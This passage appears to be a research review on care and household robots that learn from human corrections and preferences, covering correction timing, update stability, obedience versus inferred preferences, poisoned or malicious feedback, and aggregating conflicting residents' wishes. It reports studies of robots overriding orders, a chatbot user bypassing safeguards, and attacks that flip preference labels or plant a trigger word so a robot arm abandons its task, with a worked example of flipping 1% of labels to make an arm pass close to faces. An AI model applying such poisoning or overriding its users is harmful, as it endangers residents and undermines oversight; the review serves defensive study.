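People need time to notice an error and decide to step in. Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons measured this delay in *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*. Eight people supervised a robot arm that put a peg in a hole, poured from a cup, and drew and erased a square. The arm made planned errors, and participants typically responded two to four seconds after an error began. They tended to react sooner to safety errors, such as a collision, than to task failures.

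On the 15-second trips in the 2017 study of household tasks, a delay of two to four seconds would take up about an eighth to a quarter of the journey. A robot that passes too close to someone's face may be over the table by the time she pushes it. The basic update rule then changes the path near the point of contact, although the arm has already passed the part she objected to.

Pang and colleagues therefore had the robot treat its motion just before the push as an example of what not to do. Their method represents a task as a map of how much time the robot should spend in each position. Good examples raise the values on the map and bad examples lower them. In a cup-carrying task with one demonstration and four corrections, using only the corrected motion cut the error in the cup's angle by more than 30% compared with learning from demonstrations alone. Also counting the motion before the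 push as a bad example increased the reduction to nearly 50%. In a whiteboard-wiping task, the best version also counted as bad the motion the robot had been about to make in the next 1.5 seconds. It left about half as much writing on the board as learning from demonstrations alone.

In the same experiments, participants also corrected runs that had no error. They spent about as long correcting these as the faulty runs, and sometimes pushed harder. Pang and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect errors and didn't trust the robot. Participants knew that errors were coming, so this may happen less often in a home. But a nervous user would cause a robot of this kind to record good behaviour as something to avoid. A fixed time window can cause the same mistake. If it is long enough to include a slow reaction to a badly drawn square, it will also include several seconds of faultless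 motion when a user reacts quickly to a near collision.

### Keeping the weights from swinging

Even a person who corrects the right feature at the right time may push too hard. If the robot then overcorrects, the person pushes it back, and the weight the robot gives that feature can keep swinging without settling. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that, for this reason, alternates between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it.

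They treat learning as a dynamical system, meaning something whose state changes over time by a fixed rule, like a pendulum. The state is the robot's current set of weights, and it should come to rest at the weights the person has in mind. For this to happen, each correction should leave the weights closer to the true ones than before. If e is the gap between the true weights and the current ones, and s is the change that a correction makes, the condition is

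‖s‖² < 2 e · s

With a single weight, a correction shrinks the gap between the robot's weight and the person's true weight only if the change is in the right direction and less than twice the gap. Suppose the robot's weight on height is −0.10 and the person's true weight is −0.15. A push that changes the robot's weight by −0.08 overshoots to −0.18, but the gap still shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03. A push that changes it by −0.12 takes it to −0.22, and the gap grows to 0.07. With several weights, an accidental change to one can cancel out progress on another.

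A deployed robot can't check this condition because it doesn't have access to the true weights. StROL therefore prepares the learning rule before deployment. It simulates many people with known weights and the pushes they would give, including random errors. It then trains a neural network to adjust the ordinary update so that the condition holds for as many of these pushes as possible. The adjustment can be no larger than the original update, so a person's push still affects the result.

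Mehta and colleagues wanted an alternative to the remedies above because the one-feature rule is slow, learning one weight at a time, and the test for irrelevant pushes can stop a robot from learning at all if its user's pushes are very erratic. A resident with a tremor could easily push this way. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, their alternative, StROL, learned more accurately than both methods and needed less correction time (p < 0.05). With the older methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections, and others kept correcting for a long time with poor results.

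StROL depends on the designer's guess about what people are likely to want. It had the best results overall in the study, even though one of the three tasks lay outside that guess. But in simulations with a robot arm where the guess was wrong, it did no better than the ordinary rule. Mehta and colleagues also warn that too strong an adjustment can pull the weights towards the expected preferences and prevent a person from teaching anything else. A robot prepared for typical residents could then fail to adapt to one with unusual wishes. The robot in the study started afresh for each trial, so it is unclear how the weights would behave over months of use. StROL also cannot help a robot that lacks the right feature, because then there are no true weights for it to settle on.

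### Following the order or the inferred preference

A robot that is unsure what a correction means could do what the person says and draw no conclusions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared this policy with one that infers the person's preferences from all their orders to date and acts on those instead. They illustrate the appeal and limits of obedience with a self-driving car, which should give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

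Milli and colleagues modeled a person who repeatedly orders a robot to take some action. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it well, with serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. The robot decides whether to follow each order. They proved that a robot that has a correct model of the person and averages over all the objectives the orders might reflect never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two do equally well only if the person always gives the best possible order. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding orders, but the longer it takes to learn from them.

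A robot that acts on its own model of what the user wants has to disobey some orders. As it learns more, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only those that match what it would have done anyway. Disobeying is an advantage only as long as the model is right.

In simulations, a robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that followed every order. For example, suppose a robot scores three paths by a weighted sum of two features, whose values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third path scores highest if the weights add up to a positive number, and the first does if they add up to a negative number, so the middle path never beats both of the others. If a resident orders the middle path because the others would wake her neighbour, a robot with no feature for sleeping neighbours will treat her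 reasonable order as a mistake and take another path.

Robots with unnecessary features did much better in the simulations. They obeyed more often than a robot with exactly the right features, and still outperformed pure obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. This seems to conflict with the FLEX experiments, where spurious features made robots worse, probably because the data differed. Milli's simulated robots received a long series of orders about randomly generated options, which gave them enough evidence to learn that an irrelevant feature deserved no weight. The coffee robot received only a handful of corrections, at a table where a bowl and a laptop lay in the same place, so it did not have enough evidence to distinguish between them. A household robot's experience is likely to be more like the coffee robot's, at least in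 its first weeks.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot first follows every order for a trial period. After each order, it works out which weights would best explain that order alone, and checks whether those weights would have led it to the same action. If it has the right features, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot probably lacks a feature and should stay obedient. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

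The check depends on how the robot estimates the weights. If it chooses the weights that make the order most probable, ignoring its earlier beliefs, it gives the person the benefit of the doubt on a first order. A robot that also uses its earlier beliefs may reject a reasonable first order simply because it was unexpected, so a rejection would not show that a feature is missing. The first method also leads to the same actions even if the designer misjudges how often the person makes mistakes, as long as the designer has the general pattern of mistakes right.

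For a robot arm, the obedient option is close to ordinary impedance control. A designer could use it during the trial period and switch on learning only after the robot's features have explained most of a new user's corrections. Features that pass this trial could still fail later. The coffee robot's features explained everything its user said in the fourth stage, but they failed as soon as someone moved the laptop.

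## Careless, mistaken and hostile feedback

A robot that interprets feedback correctly can still learn something dangerous from it, because the person giving it may be a poor teacher, sincerely like risky behaviour, be playing, or want the robot to cause harm.

### Users who cannot teach well

The people who teach a care robot will mostly be nurses, therapists and relatives. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of this group. The researchers will recruit professionals who care for older adults, as well as family, friends and neighbours who see an older person at least monthly, all without a background in robotics or computing. Over three visits to a house at Georgia Tech, participants will teach a pair of robot arms household tasks by moving the arms by hand. On the first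 visit, for training, they will try to break tasks into steps and then watch videos of how an expert does it. On the second they will teach more tasks with automated help, and on the third they will invent their own. A comparison group will skip the training visit.

The August 2026 paper is only a plan. It gives no participant numbers or results, so it cannot yet show what carers struggle with or whether training helps them.

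*Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026), a related laboratory study by the same group, had 48 people teach a real robot arm to set a table and mix potting soil. The robot completed an average of 19% of its task checkpoints when participants could check their teaching only by replaying it on the arm. The average was 32% when they could also preview the motion in an augmented-reality headset, 31% when they got advice from a language model, and 56% when they had both. The combination did significantly better than the rest, though teaching took longer than with replay alone. Even with both kinds of help, and with teachers who were 26 years old on average, the robot missed nearly half the checkpoints.

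Some poor demonstrations are dangerous for a robot to repeat. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people taught a robot arm by hand, by joystick and by gesture. The researchers judged about 4% of the demonstrations unsafe because replaying them could have damaged the robot or the practice board. In a home, nobody would screen them. A poor demonstration can also skew the robot's objective. Mehta and Losey's method ranks a demonstration above distorted copies of itself, so a clumsy demonstration would teach the robot to prefer the clumsy path to smoother ones nearby.

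It is uncertain how much training or practice would help. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), people who received a score for their demonstrations kept little of their improvement once the scores stopped. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) followed people who taught a robot to recognise objects over five sessions. In the last session, people with robot-programming experience showed it an average of 6.75 images per object, and the others showed it 3.91. More images do not guarantee better teaching, but the novices were still teaching differently from the experienced users. However, Moorman and colleagues chose repeated visits because earlier research had found that people get better at guiding a robot arm by hand.

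### Users who approve of something unsafe

Skilled teaching does not help if the user wants something unsafe. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023) let 30 people tune how a real robot arm handed them an object. As in an eye test, each person repeatedly tried two versions and picked one. They chose handovers that were faster (p < 0.001), closer to them (p < 0.01) and easier to pull from the gripper (p < 0.02) than the middle of the range on offer.

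The designers fixed the range of settings in advance, with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, so that nobody could choose anything extreme. The robot let go only when someone pulled with at least 13 newtons, and many participants said they would have liked a lower minimum. A lower minimum could allow an accidental knock to make the robot drop what it is holding. Even within the permitted range, four handovers failed because the release triggered by mistake.

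*Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016) found a strong preference for fast handovers when the person was moving, yet the behaviour the robot learned also reduced the forces and jerks on the person. More worryingly, people can mark a robot down for being careful. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), participants rated a robot that slowed down while avoiding a person as more hesitant (p < 0.001), weaker (p = 0.001) and rougher (p = 0.037) than one that sped up. A robot that learned from such ratings would learn to speed up near people.

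### People who test or tease the robot

Feedback sometimes expresses no preference. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a user in real chatbot logs who tricked a model into bypassing its safeguards, then praised the resulting answers. A system that learned from praise would have counted those answers as successes.

A teenager might cheer as a joke when a robot's arm swings close to their brother's head. The teenager may soon forget the joke, but the robot would keep the change to its objectives. Someone testing whether the robot learns is also likely to repeat the same feedback until it does, and the robot could easily mistake that for a strong and consistent preference.

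### How a few false preferences shift an objective

An attacker can choose which feedback to falsify. This matters most when a robot learns from preference labels, which record which of two behaviours a person preferred. Suppose a maker collects 1,000 labels from its users. In 980 of the comparisons, both paths keep the arm equally far from people's faces. In the other 20, one path keeps it a metre farther away, and people chose that path 18 times. Under the model of choice described earlier, the best-fitting weight on distance is ln(18/2), or about 2.2, so the robot keeps away from faces.

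If someone reverses 10 of those 18 labels, the count becomes 8 to 12 and the weight becomes ln(8/12), or about −0.4, so the robot prefers to pass close. Only 1% of all the labels are false, and a test on the other 980 comparisons would not reveal the problem.

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed labels in tests on simulated robots so that the learned reward would rank a chosen behaviour above others. For a one-legged hopping robot, this succeeded more than 60% of the time with 5% of the labels reversed, and about 90% of the time with 10%. For a simulated arm and a walking robot, reversing 10% of the labels succeeded just over half the time. Making a chosen behaviour rank low was easier, and with the hopping robot it worked nearly every time with only 1% of the labels reversed. An attacker could use this to make a safe behaviour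 score badly. With 1% to 5% of the labels reversed, the reward's overall accuracy hardly changed.

Objectives that are simple weighted sums may be harder to corrupt than neural networks. In a test on product recommendations, Wu and colleagues had to falsify 10% of the labels for their attack to succeed every time against a weighted sum, and 5% against a neural network.

A large number of honest users may not cancel out a few false labels. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a language model that learned from users' upvotes and downvotes. With 100 false votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model picked the false answer to multiple-choice questions 73% of the time, compared with 34% without false votes. The number of false votes mattered more than their share. But when the model answered in its own words, it rarely made false claims unless there were very many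 false votes. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who adds false preferences may need a large set of them.

None of these experiments gave false preference labels to a physical robot. The nearest evidence concerns false demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a real arm to pick up a toy brick, using 320 honest demonstrations and three false ones. On ordinary commands it succeeded about half the time, as it did without the false data. When a command contained a certain word, it moved to a fixed pose and never completed the task. The same word also lowered the success rate of an arm trained only on honest demonstrations, but only to 28%. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaced five of 500 demonstrations with false ones and describes a real-robot setup. These figures are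 weak evidence of how many false labels a real robot could withstand, because a false demonstration shows the robot what movements to make, while a false label affects its movements only through the objective.

Researchers have studied attacks less than collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

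### Checking who gave the feedback and limiting its effect

If a robot can identify who pushed it, it can be set not to learn from strangers, and an engineer can later remove one person's feedback. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people different levels of authority. A guest could ask the robot to fetch things but could not lift the homeowner's ban on entering a certain room. Levels of authority do not protect against a careless homeowner, and Tsai and colleagues point out that an authorised command can still be physically unsafe.

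It is also hard to tell from a push who gave it. The robot would have to recognise faces or voices, or users would have to carry a tag. A robot that relies on voices may treat a resident with impaired speech as a stranger. She then could not teach it anything, and if the check applied to every push, she could not move the arm away from her face. The robot should therefore give way to anyone who pushes it, and check identity only before it changes its objective.

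Another defence is to limit how much any one person can change. Wu and colleagues describe a language-model dataset in which 70 people labelled about 330,000 pairs of answers, so four malicious people could have corrupted nearly 6% of it. They recommend spreading the work over many people and having several people judge each pair, with the majority view deciding. But a home may have only one or two users, too few for either measure. Across a fleet of robots, a majority vote would also override people whose bodies work differently from most, as well as people who simply have different tastes. In *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints* (2020), participants who reported less arm mobility showed the clearest preference for handovers adapted to the user's arm.

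In a single home, the maker could cap how far a weight can move in a day. If the tea robot's weight on distance could rise by at most 0.1 a day, one visitor's mischief would have little effect. But that robot takes the wide path only when the weight is above 4, so a woman whose robot started at 2 would have to keep pushing the arm away for three weeks before it changed its path.

### Discounting unusual feedback

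A robot could instead discard feedback that looks suspicious. Wu and colleagues tested several defenses on their simulated robots, including two filters of this kind, which mostly made little difference. A third method, which makes learning less sensitive to individual labels, helped considerably with the hopping and walking robots but not with the arm. When 10% of the labels were false, the attacks remained fairly successful against all the defenses. Checking labels by hand doesn't solve the problem either, because a false label can look just like an honest but unusual preference.

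Filters can also make learning from honest people worse. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes a teacher who errs mostly when two behaviours are nearly equal from one who errs at random, even on easy comparisons. Many filters are built to detect random errors. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers whose errors depended on what they were watching, for example when two motions looked alike. In most settings, a learning method without a filter could outperform one with a leading filter.

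A resident with a tremor may well make systematic mistakes, because her pushes are least accurate where the robot needs a fine adjustment. Bobu and colleagues' test for irrelevant pushes could wrongly dismiss hers. If her hand shakes and the 5-newton downward push in the earlier example carries 4 newtons sideways instead of 1, β falls from 1.5 to 3 / (2(41 − 25)), or about 0.09, even though she wanted the same thing. Comparing her pushes with her own earlier ones would be fairer, but the robot would have to know who she is and trust her long enough to build up a record.

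### Asking before learning

A robot could ask the user to confirm a change in its behavior before making it permanent. This would catch an accidental push, and perhaps a joke. It would not stop an attacker or someone who sincerely wants faster handovers, because both would say yes.

Answering a robot's questions is also a burden. *EgoAsk* (2026) used a single tidying session in a simulated home to test a system for teaching household robots about a user's belongings. Participants complained of delayed questions and trouble with speech input. A resident with impaired speech would need another way to answer, such as a large button, and one who tires easily may start agreeing to everything.

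A user's answer is not very useful if she does not know what she is agreeing to. In *Teaching the Teacher*, participants who had both headset previews and advice from a language model predicted the robot's performance better than those who could only replay motions on the arm. A preview before each question might help users understand what they are agreeing to, but participants with less robotics experience used the previews less.

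### Limits that feedback cannot change

The minimum pull in the handover study stayed at 13 newtons no matter how many people wanted it lower. Tsai and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea, in which the robot would store each safety requirement separately from its current task and record who set it. Each requirement would stay in force until an authorised person changed it or physical evidence showed that it no longer applied. An exception to one requirement would not weaken the others. They leave open whether a robot's neural network would still maintain this separation after further training.

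Fixed limits are the strongest of these defences because they work without anyone judging whether feedback was clumsy, playful or malicious. But they cover only the dangers designers thought of and suit only the people they had in mind. The participants in the handover study were healthy and aged 19 to 38. Thirteen newtons is about the weight of a 1.3-kilogram bag, and a frail resident may not be able to pull that hard to free a cup. The participants wanted a lower minimum to save effort, but she may need one to get her drink.

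Someone therefore needs the authority to change the limit for her. An occupational therapist, for example, could try a lower setting with a cold drink in a lidded cup before allowing hot tea. The therapist's login would need better protection than anyone else's, because an attacker who stole it could change the limits.

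## Users who want different things

Two honest and competent users can still pull a robot's objective in opposite directions. Suppose the tea robot serves Anna and Ben, who live in the same care home. Anna wants the robot's arm to stay far from her face. Ben has stiff shoulders and can't reach far for a cup, so he wants the arm close. The robot raises its weight on distance from people by a fixed amount, α, each time Anna pushes the arm away, and lowers it by α each time Ben pulls the arm towards him.

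If Anna corrects the robot three times a day and Ben once, the weight rises by 2α a day. With an α of 0.1 and a starting weight of 2, it reaches 4 after ten days, and any further rise makes the robot take the wide path past everyone, including Ben. He needs his tea as much as before, but Anna has pushed more often, perhaps only because she drinks more tea or has stronger arms. Once she is satisfied she will stop pushing, so Ben's next pull can bring the arm back near her face, and they may go on correcting the robot for as long as they live there.

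The update rule causes this because it treats every push as evidence about a single set of weights, whoever gave it. If the maker changed the rule to count each person equally, however often they push, Anna's +α and Ben's −α would average to zero. A weight that started at zero would stay there, and the robot would take the quickest route without regard to distance. That route may be too close for Anna and still out of Ben's reach. The robot would also learn a weight of zero from two people who didn't care about distance.

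### Ways to combine what people want

The simplest remedy is a profile for each person, so that the robot uses Anna's weight at her armchair and Ben's at his. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving people clear controls to reset, pause or review such adaptations, including how closely a robot approaches. But the robot has to identify the person in front of it, and profiles don't help when one movement affects several people.

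Suppose Anna, Ben and a third resident, Carla, sit together, and the robot has to keep the same distance from all of them. Anna wants 0.8 m, Ben 0.3 m and Carla 0.4 m. The table compares three rules for choosing the distance, first with honest answers and then with Anna claiming to want 1.7 m.

| Rule | Distance with honest answers | Distance if Anna exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 m | 0.80 m |
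| Protect the worst-off (smallest gap for the least satisfied person) | 0.55 m | 1.00 m |
| Median (the middle answer) | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |

If Anna exaggerates, the averaging rule gives her exactly the distance she wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that this works against a common family of methods for learning from demonstrations, which match the average features of everyone's demonstrations. A person's best lie is their own ideal multiplied by the number of people, minus what the others demonstrated, which for Anna is 3 × 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.7. A computer found the best misleading demonstration very quickly in a simulated grid, so the difficulty of the calculation offers no protection.

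Users have less reason to lie about their preferences when a demonstration has direct consequences for them. If Anna drags the arm 1.7 m away while it is serving her, she has to get up to fetch her cup, whereas moving a slider in an app has no such consequence. Fickinger and colleagues calculated this effect for a vote among three people on three options. When voters cared only about the result, a third of possible preferences gave a voter a reason to lie. When they cared equally about the result and the direct consequences of their own choice, this fell to a ninth. Users may therefore express their preferences more honestly when they correct a robot during real work than when they use a settings menu.

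Protecting the worst-off person is even easier to exploit than averaging in this example. It also requires a way to compare one person's loss with another's. The table gives loss in metres, but a robot half a metre too close may frighten Anna, while one half a metre too far away may leave Ben without a drink.

If each person chooses between only one pair of behaviours, their choices don't show how strongly they feel. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain that an evenly split vote could come from people who don't care or from two groups with strong and opposite wishes. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel, though this signal would be hard to read for a resident with slow hands.

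Exaggerating doesn't help Anna under the median, because her answer is the highest whether she says 0.8 m or 1.7 m. Two users have no middle answer, but a designer can add a "phantom" voter with fixed preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits this idea to Hervé Moulin. The phantom's preference could be the maker's tested default. If that is 0.5 m, the robot keeps 0.5 m from Anna and Ben when they sit together, and neither gains by exaggerating. The drawback is that the median ignores how far away the other answers are. At the table for three, it leaves Anna 0.4 m short of what she wants, and it would do so even if the arm terrified her.

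Giving users fixed ranks of authority avoids this arithmetic. If a nurse's correction always overrides a resident's, the robot can act at once, but the resident loses every disagreement, including those that matter far more to her than to the nurse. Asking people to settle a disagreement themselves can reveal reasons that a push on the robot can't convey, such as Ben's stiff shoulders. But discussion takes time and favours whoever argues best, and a robot that chooses whom to ask can bias the outcome.

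### What voting theory rules out

When a company trains a shared model on many users' choices, the training works like an election, even if nobody planned one. Suppose five residents compare three ways for a robot to serve them at the table, with its arm staying near, at a medium distance, or far away. From best to worst, three residents rank these near, medium, far, and the other two rank them medium, far, near.

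According to Halpern and colleagues, if the learned objective can give each option any score, the standard method ranks options as the Borda count does, by how often each would win against a randomly chosen rival. Medium wins seven of its ten comparisons, near wins six and far wins two. The robot therefore serves at a medium distance, although three of the five residents prefer near. This result depends on which options the company happened to show people. If the engineers had left out the far option, which nobody prefers to medium, near would have won by three votes to two.

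Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every voting method has some defect of this general kind. He considered procedures that turn individual rankings into one group ranking, and set five conditions:

- The procedure works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
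- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. The Borda count fails the last, as the five residents show, and majority voting fails the second. If a robot must decide which of three rooms to clean first, its three users' rankings can form a cycle. One resident ranks the rooms kitchen, lounge, hall; another ranks them lounge, hall, kitchen; and the third ranks them hall, kitchen, lounge. Two prefer the kitchen to the lounge, two prefer the lounge to the hall, and two prefer the hall to the kitchen, so whichever room the robot cleans first, a majority would have preferred another. The robot could pick a room at random each day, which Halpern and colleagues describe as a principled response to such cycles. That seems fair for cleaning rooms, but it seems reckless to choose at random how close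 to swing an arm.

Arrow's theorem is narrower than its reputation suggests. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, although two users can still tie. It covers only methods that take rankings as input, not those in which people grade each option. It also assumes that people might hold any combination of preferences. That assumption fails if everyone has a favourite distance and likes other distances less the farther they are from it. A majority vote among an odd number of people then always produces a ranking, with the median favourite first. Such preferences are plausible for a single feature but less so for a whole objective, where residents may trade off distance, speed and noise in different ways. The theorem also doesn't apply if the robot gives Anna and Ben separate profiles, because the robot then needs no group ranking.

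Halpern and colleagues report a proof that an objective that scores behaviour with a weighted sum, when fitted to people's comparisons in the usual way, can rank two options in the opposite order from every person. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may misrank a pair on which everyone agrees. If most comparisons in a fleet's data concern speed, for example, the robots could rank the less cautious option higher in a rare case where every user wanted more caution.

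### Weighing reasons instead of counting corrections

A robot could ask why people disagree before deciding between them. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose a method that represents each person's reasons as arguments in a graph. Their example is a robot that guides older people through tests of balance and walking. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the person taking it may disagree about whether to repeat it.

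The method has four steps:

1. The robot collects the users' arguments, such as "I'm short on time", and adds its own observations, such as a loss of balance.
2. It links each argument to the ones it supports or attacks. The two options, repeating and not repeating, are also nodes in the graph.
3. Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1. The robot adjusts each score according to the arguments for and against it.
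4. It chooses the option with the higher final score. If the two tie, it can ask the users for more arguments.

To adjust a score, the robot adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments and subtracts those of the attacking ones. If the total is E, it calculates E² / (1 + E²). A positive total moves the score that fraction of the way towards 1, and a negative one moves it that fraction of the way towards 0.

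In one worked case, the caregiver gives two arguments for repeating the test: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The older person gives one argument against, a lack of time. All base scores are 0.5. The total for repeating, E, is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a fraction of 0.2 and a final score of 0.6. Not repeating scores 0.4, so the robot would repeat the test. Then the person loses their balance. This supports the argument that they might fall, raising its strength from 0.5 to 0.6, and the total for repeating drops to −0.1. The final scores become 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot decides against repeating the test.

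Anyone can inspect the graph and see which reason determined the robot's decision, which is an advantage over a revised weight. The graph also adapts without retraining. In another case, a caregiver is rushed because the waiting room is full, and she gives that argument a base score of 0.9. When some patients cancel, she lowers the score to 0.6, and the robot's decision changes.

Civit and colleagues used a computer to test the method on every combination of arguments, with all base scores set to 0.5. The table gives the share of combinations that led to each decision.

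| Who wants to repeat the test | Combinations included | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older person | All 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Older person | Those with a risk of falling | 0.0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Caregiver | All 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| Caregiver | Those with a risk of falling | 11.7% | 85.4% | 2.9% |

The last row is the most worrying. In more than a tenth of the combinations, the robot repeats the test even though the older person doesn't want to and the robot has detected a risk of falling, because the caregiver's arguments outweigh both. In the worked case, one more argument of strength 0.5 from the caregiver would have raised the score for repeating to about 0.57. Counting arguments thus restores the advantage that counting pushes gave Anna.

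These percentages don't predict how often a real robot would make each choice, since some combinations are much more likely than others, and no live users took part in the evaluation. The robot doesn't find the arguments itself; Civit and colleagues drew them up with health professionals and older people, and users choose beforehand which ones they agree with. Arguments linked directly to an option influence the result about ten times as much as those one step removed, so whoever draws the graph has considerable power. Giving caregivers' health arguments a higher base score might improve some decisions, but Civit and colleagues warn that it could systematically override the people receiving care.

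### What current systems do by default

Many newer robots plan their actions with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text. Such a model favours some people's interests over others' before any user corrects it. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces a test called RobotValues to measure these tendencies. It contains 8,707 computer-generated household scenes and 59,612 possible actions, each labelled with the human value it puts first. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her.

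Han and colleagues tested ten models used in robotics. Left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their own choice, and 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted. Random guessing would have scored about 20%. The models often failed even when they could identify which value an action served, so misunderstanding the options explains only some of the failures.

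A household that tells such a robot to put privacy first may therefore see little change. Most of the models were small, with two to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may follow instructions better. After Han and colleagues trained one model on part of the data, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. But that training makes a model follow whichever value is in the instruction, and doesn't determine which member of the household may give the instruction.

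*COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for household robots that lets a single user decide how the robot should handle conflicts. It distinguishes four kinds: the object the robot needs is missing, another person speaks to the robot, another person is using the space, or an object is in the wrong state, such as a closed door. The user picks a solution for each of 20 example conflicts and marks how urgent it is. When a conflict arises, a language model infers from these answers what the user would want. If someone is washing their hands at the sink where the robot should put an apple, the robot could wait, find another sink, ask the user for help or tell the person to leave.

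The designers collected 1,759 examples and kept 224 for testing. The best version of COMMET classified 87% of the test examples correctly, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. On those that contained a conflict, COMMET classified 77% correctly and GPT-4o 50%. The designers give no results for how well the system predicts users' preferences. Even a perfect prediction would cover only the wishes of the person who filled in the questionnaire, not those of the person at the sink, who could be a guest or a child.

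### Who decides in care, at home and at work

In a care home, many people have a claim to direct the robot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that clinicians may want detailed monitoring data while residents want limits on recording, and that staff may welcome time-saving automation while families want human contact. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* reports that 18 of 20 relatives strongly opposed robot care, even for a few hours, whatever the task.

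Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied such disagreements by consulting five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders about a robot that would take nursing home residents to therapy. Every group agreed that a resident may refuse to go, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion before accepting a refusal. Two relatives thought it should show some authority. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, but a caregiver said that some residents cannot judge the danger and that safety comes first in those cases.

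Larger studies found a similar division. Draper and Sorell's *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* drew on 21 focus groups with 123 older people and carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Zhong and Schmiedel report that these participants put the older person's autonomy first except when safety was at risk. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older people cared more than caregivers did about controlling the robot and being able to switch it off.

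Philosophers have argued for siding with the resident. According to *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, an older person and her carers can hold equally legitimate views of good care, so more evidence would not settle their disagreement, and the choice should be hers. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, argues that home robots should never act paternalistically towards competent older adults. Both arguments concern people who can decide for themselves, so they provide less guidance for a resident with dementia whose ability to do so changes over the day.

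A resident's changing capacity is harder to deal with when the robot learns from her, because what she teaches it at one hour affects what it does at another. If she is confused in the evening and pulls a hot drink towards her face, a robot that stores the correction will bring the cup closer the next morning too. If the robot instead ignores her whenever she seems confused, she can't refuse anything in the evening. A sensible approach is to let her stop or refuse the robot at any time, but to make lasting changes only when she or someone entitled to act for her confirms them at a calmer moment. The robot shouldn't assess her capacity by itself. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) similarly warns against robots that treat every moment of disorientation as a problem to correct.

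A private home usually has no nurse or written procedure to settle disputes. The owner chooses the settings, and others live with them. These studies of conflicting wishes did not include the views of children, who are least able to speak up and whose faces are closest to table height. A parent who teaches the robot to clear the dishes faster is not thinking of the toddler who will be under the table next week. A child's push, like a stranger's, should move the arm away without permanently changing the objective. *Social Telepresence Robots* describes a possible rule for care homes that would also suit guests, who haven't agreed to anything. Relatives could use a video-calling robot in a resident's own room but not in the dining room, where it would film other people.

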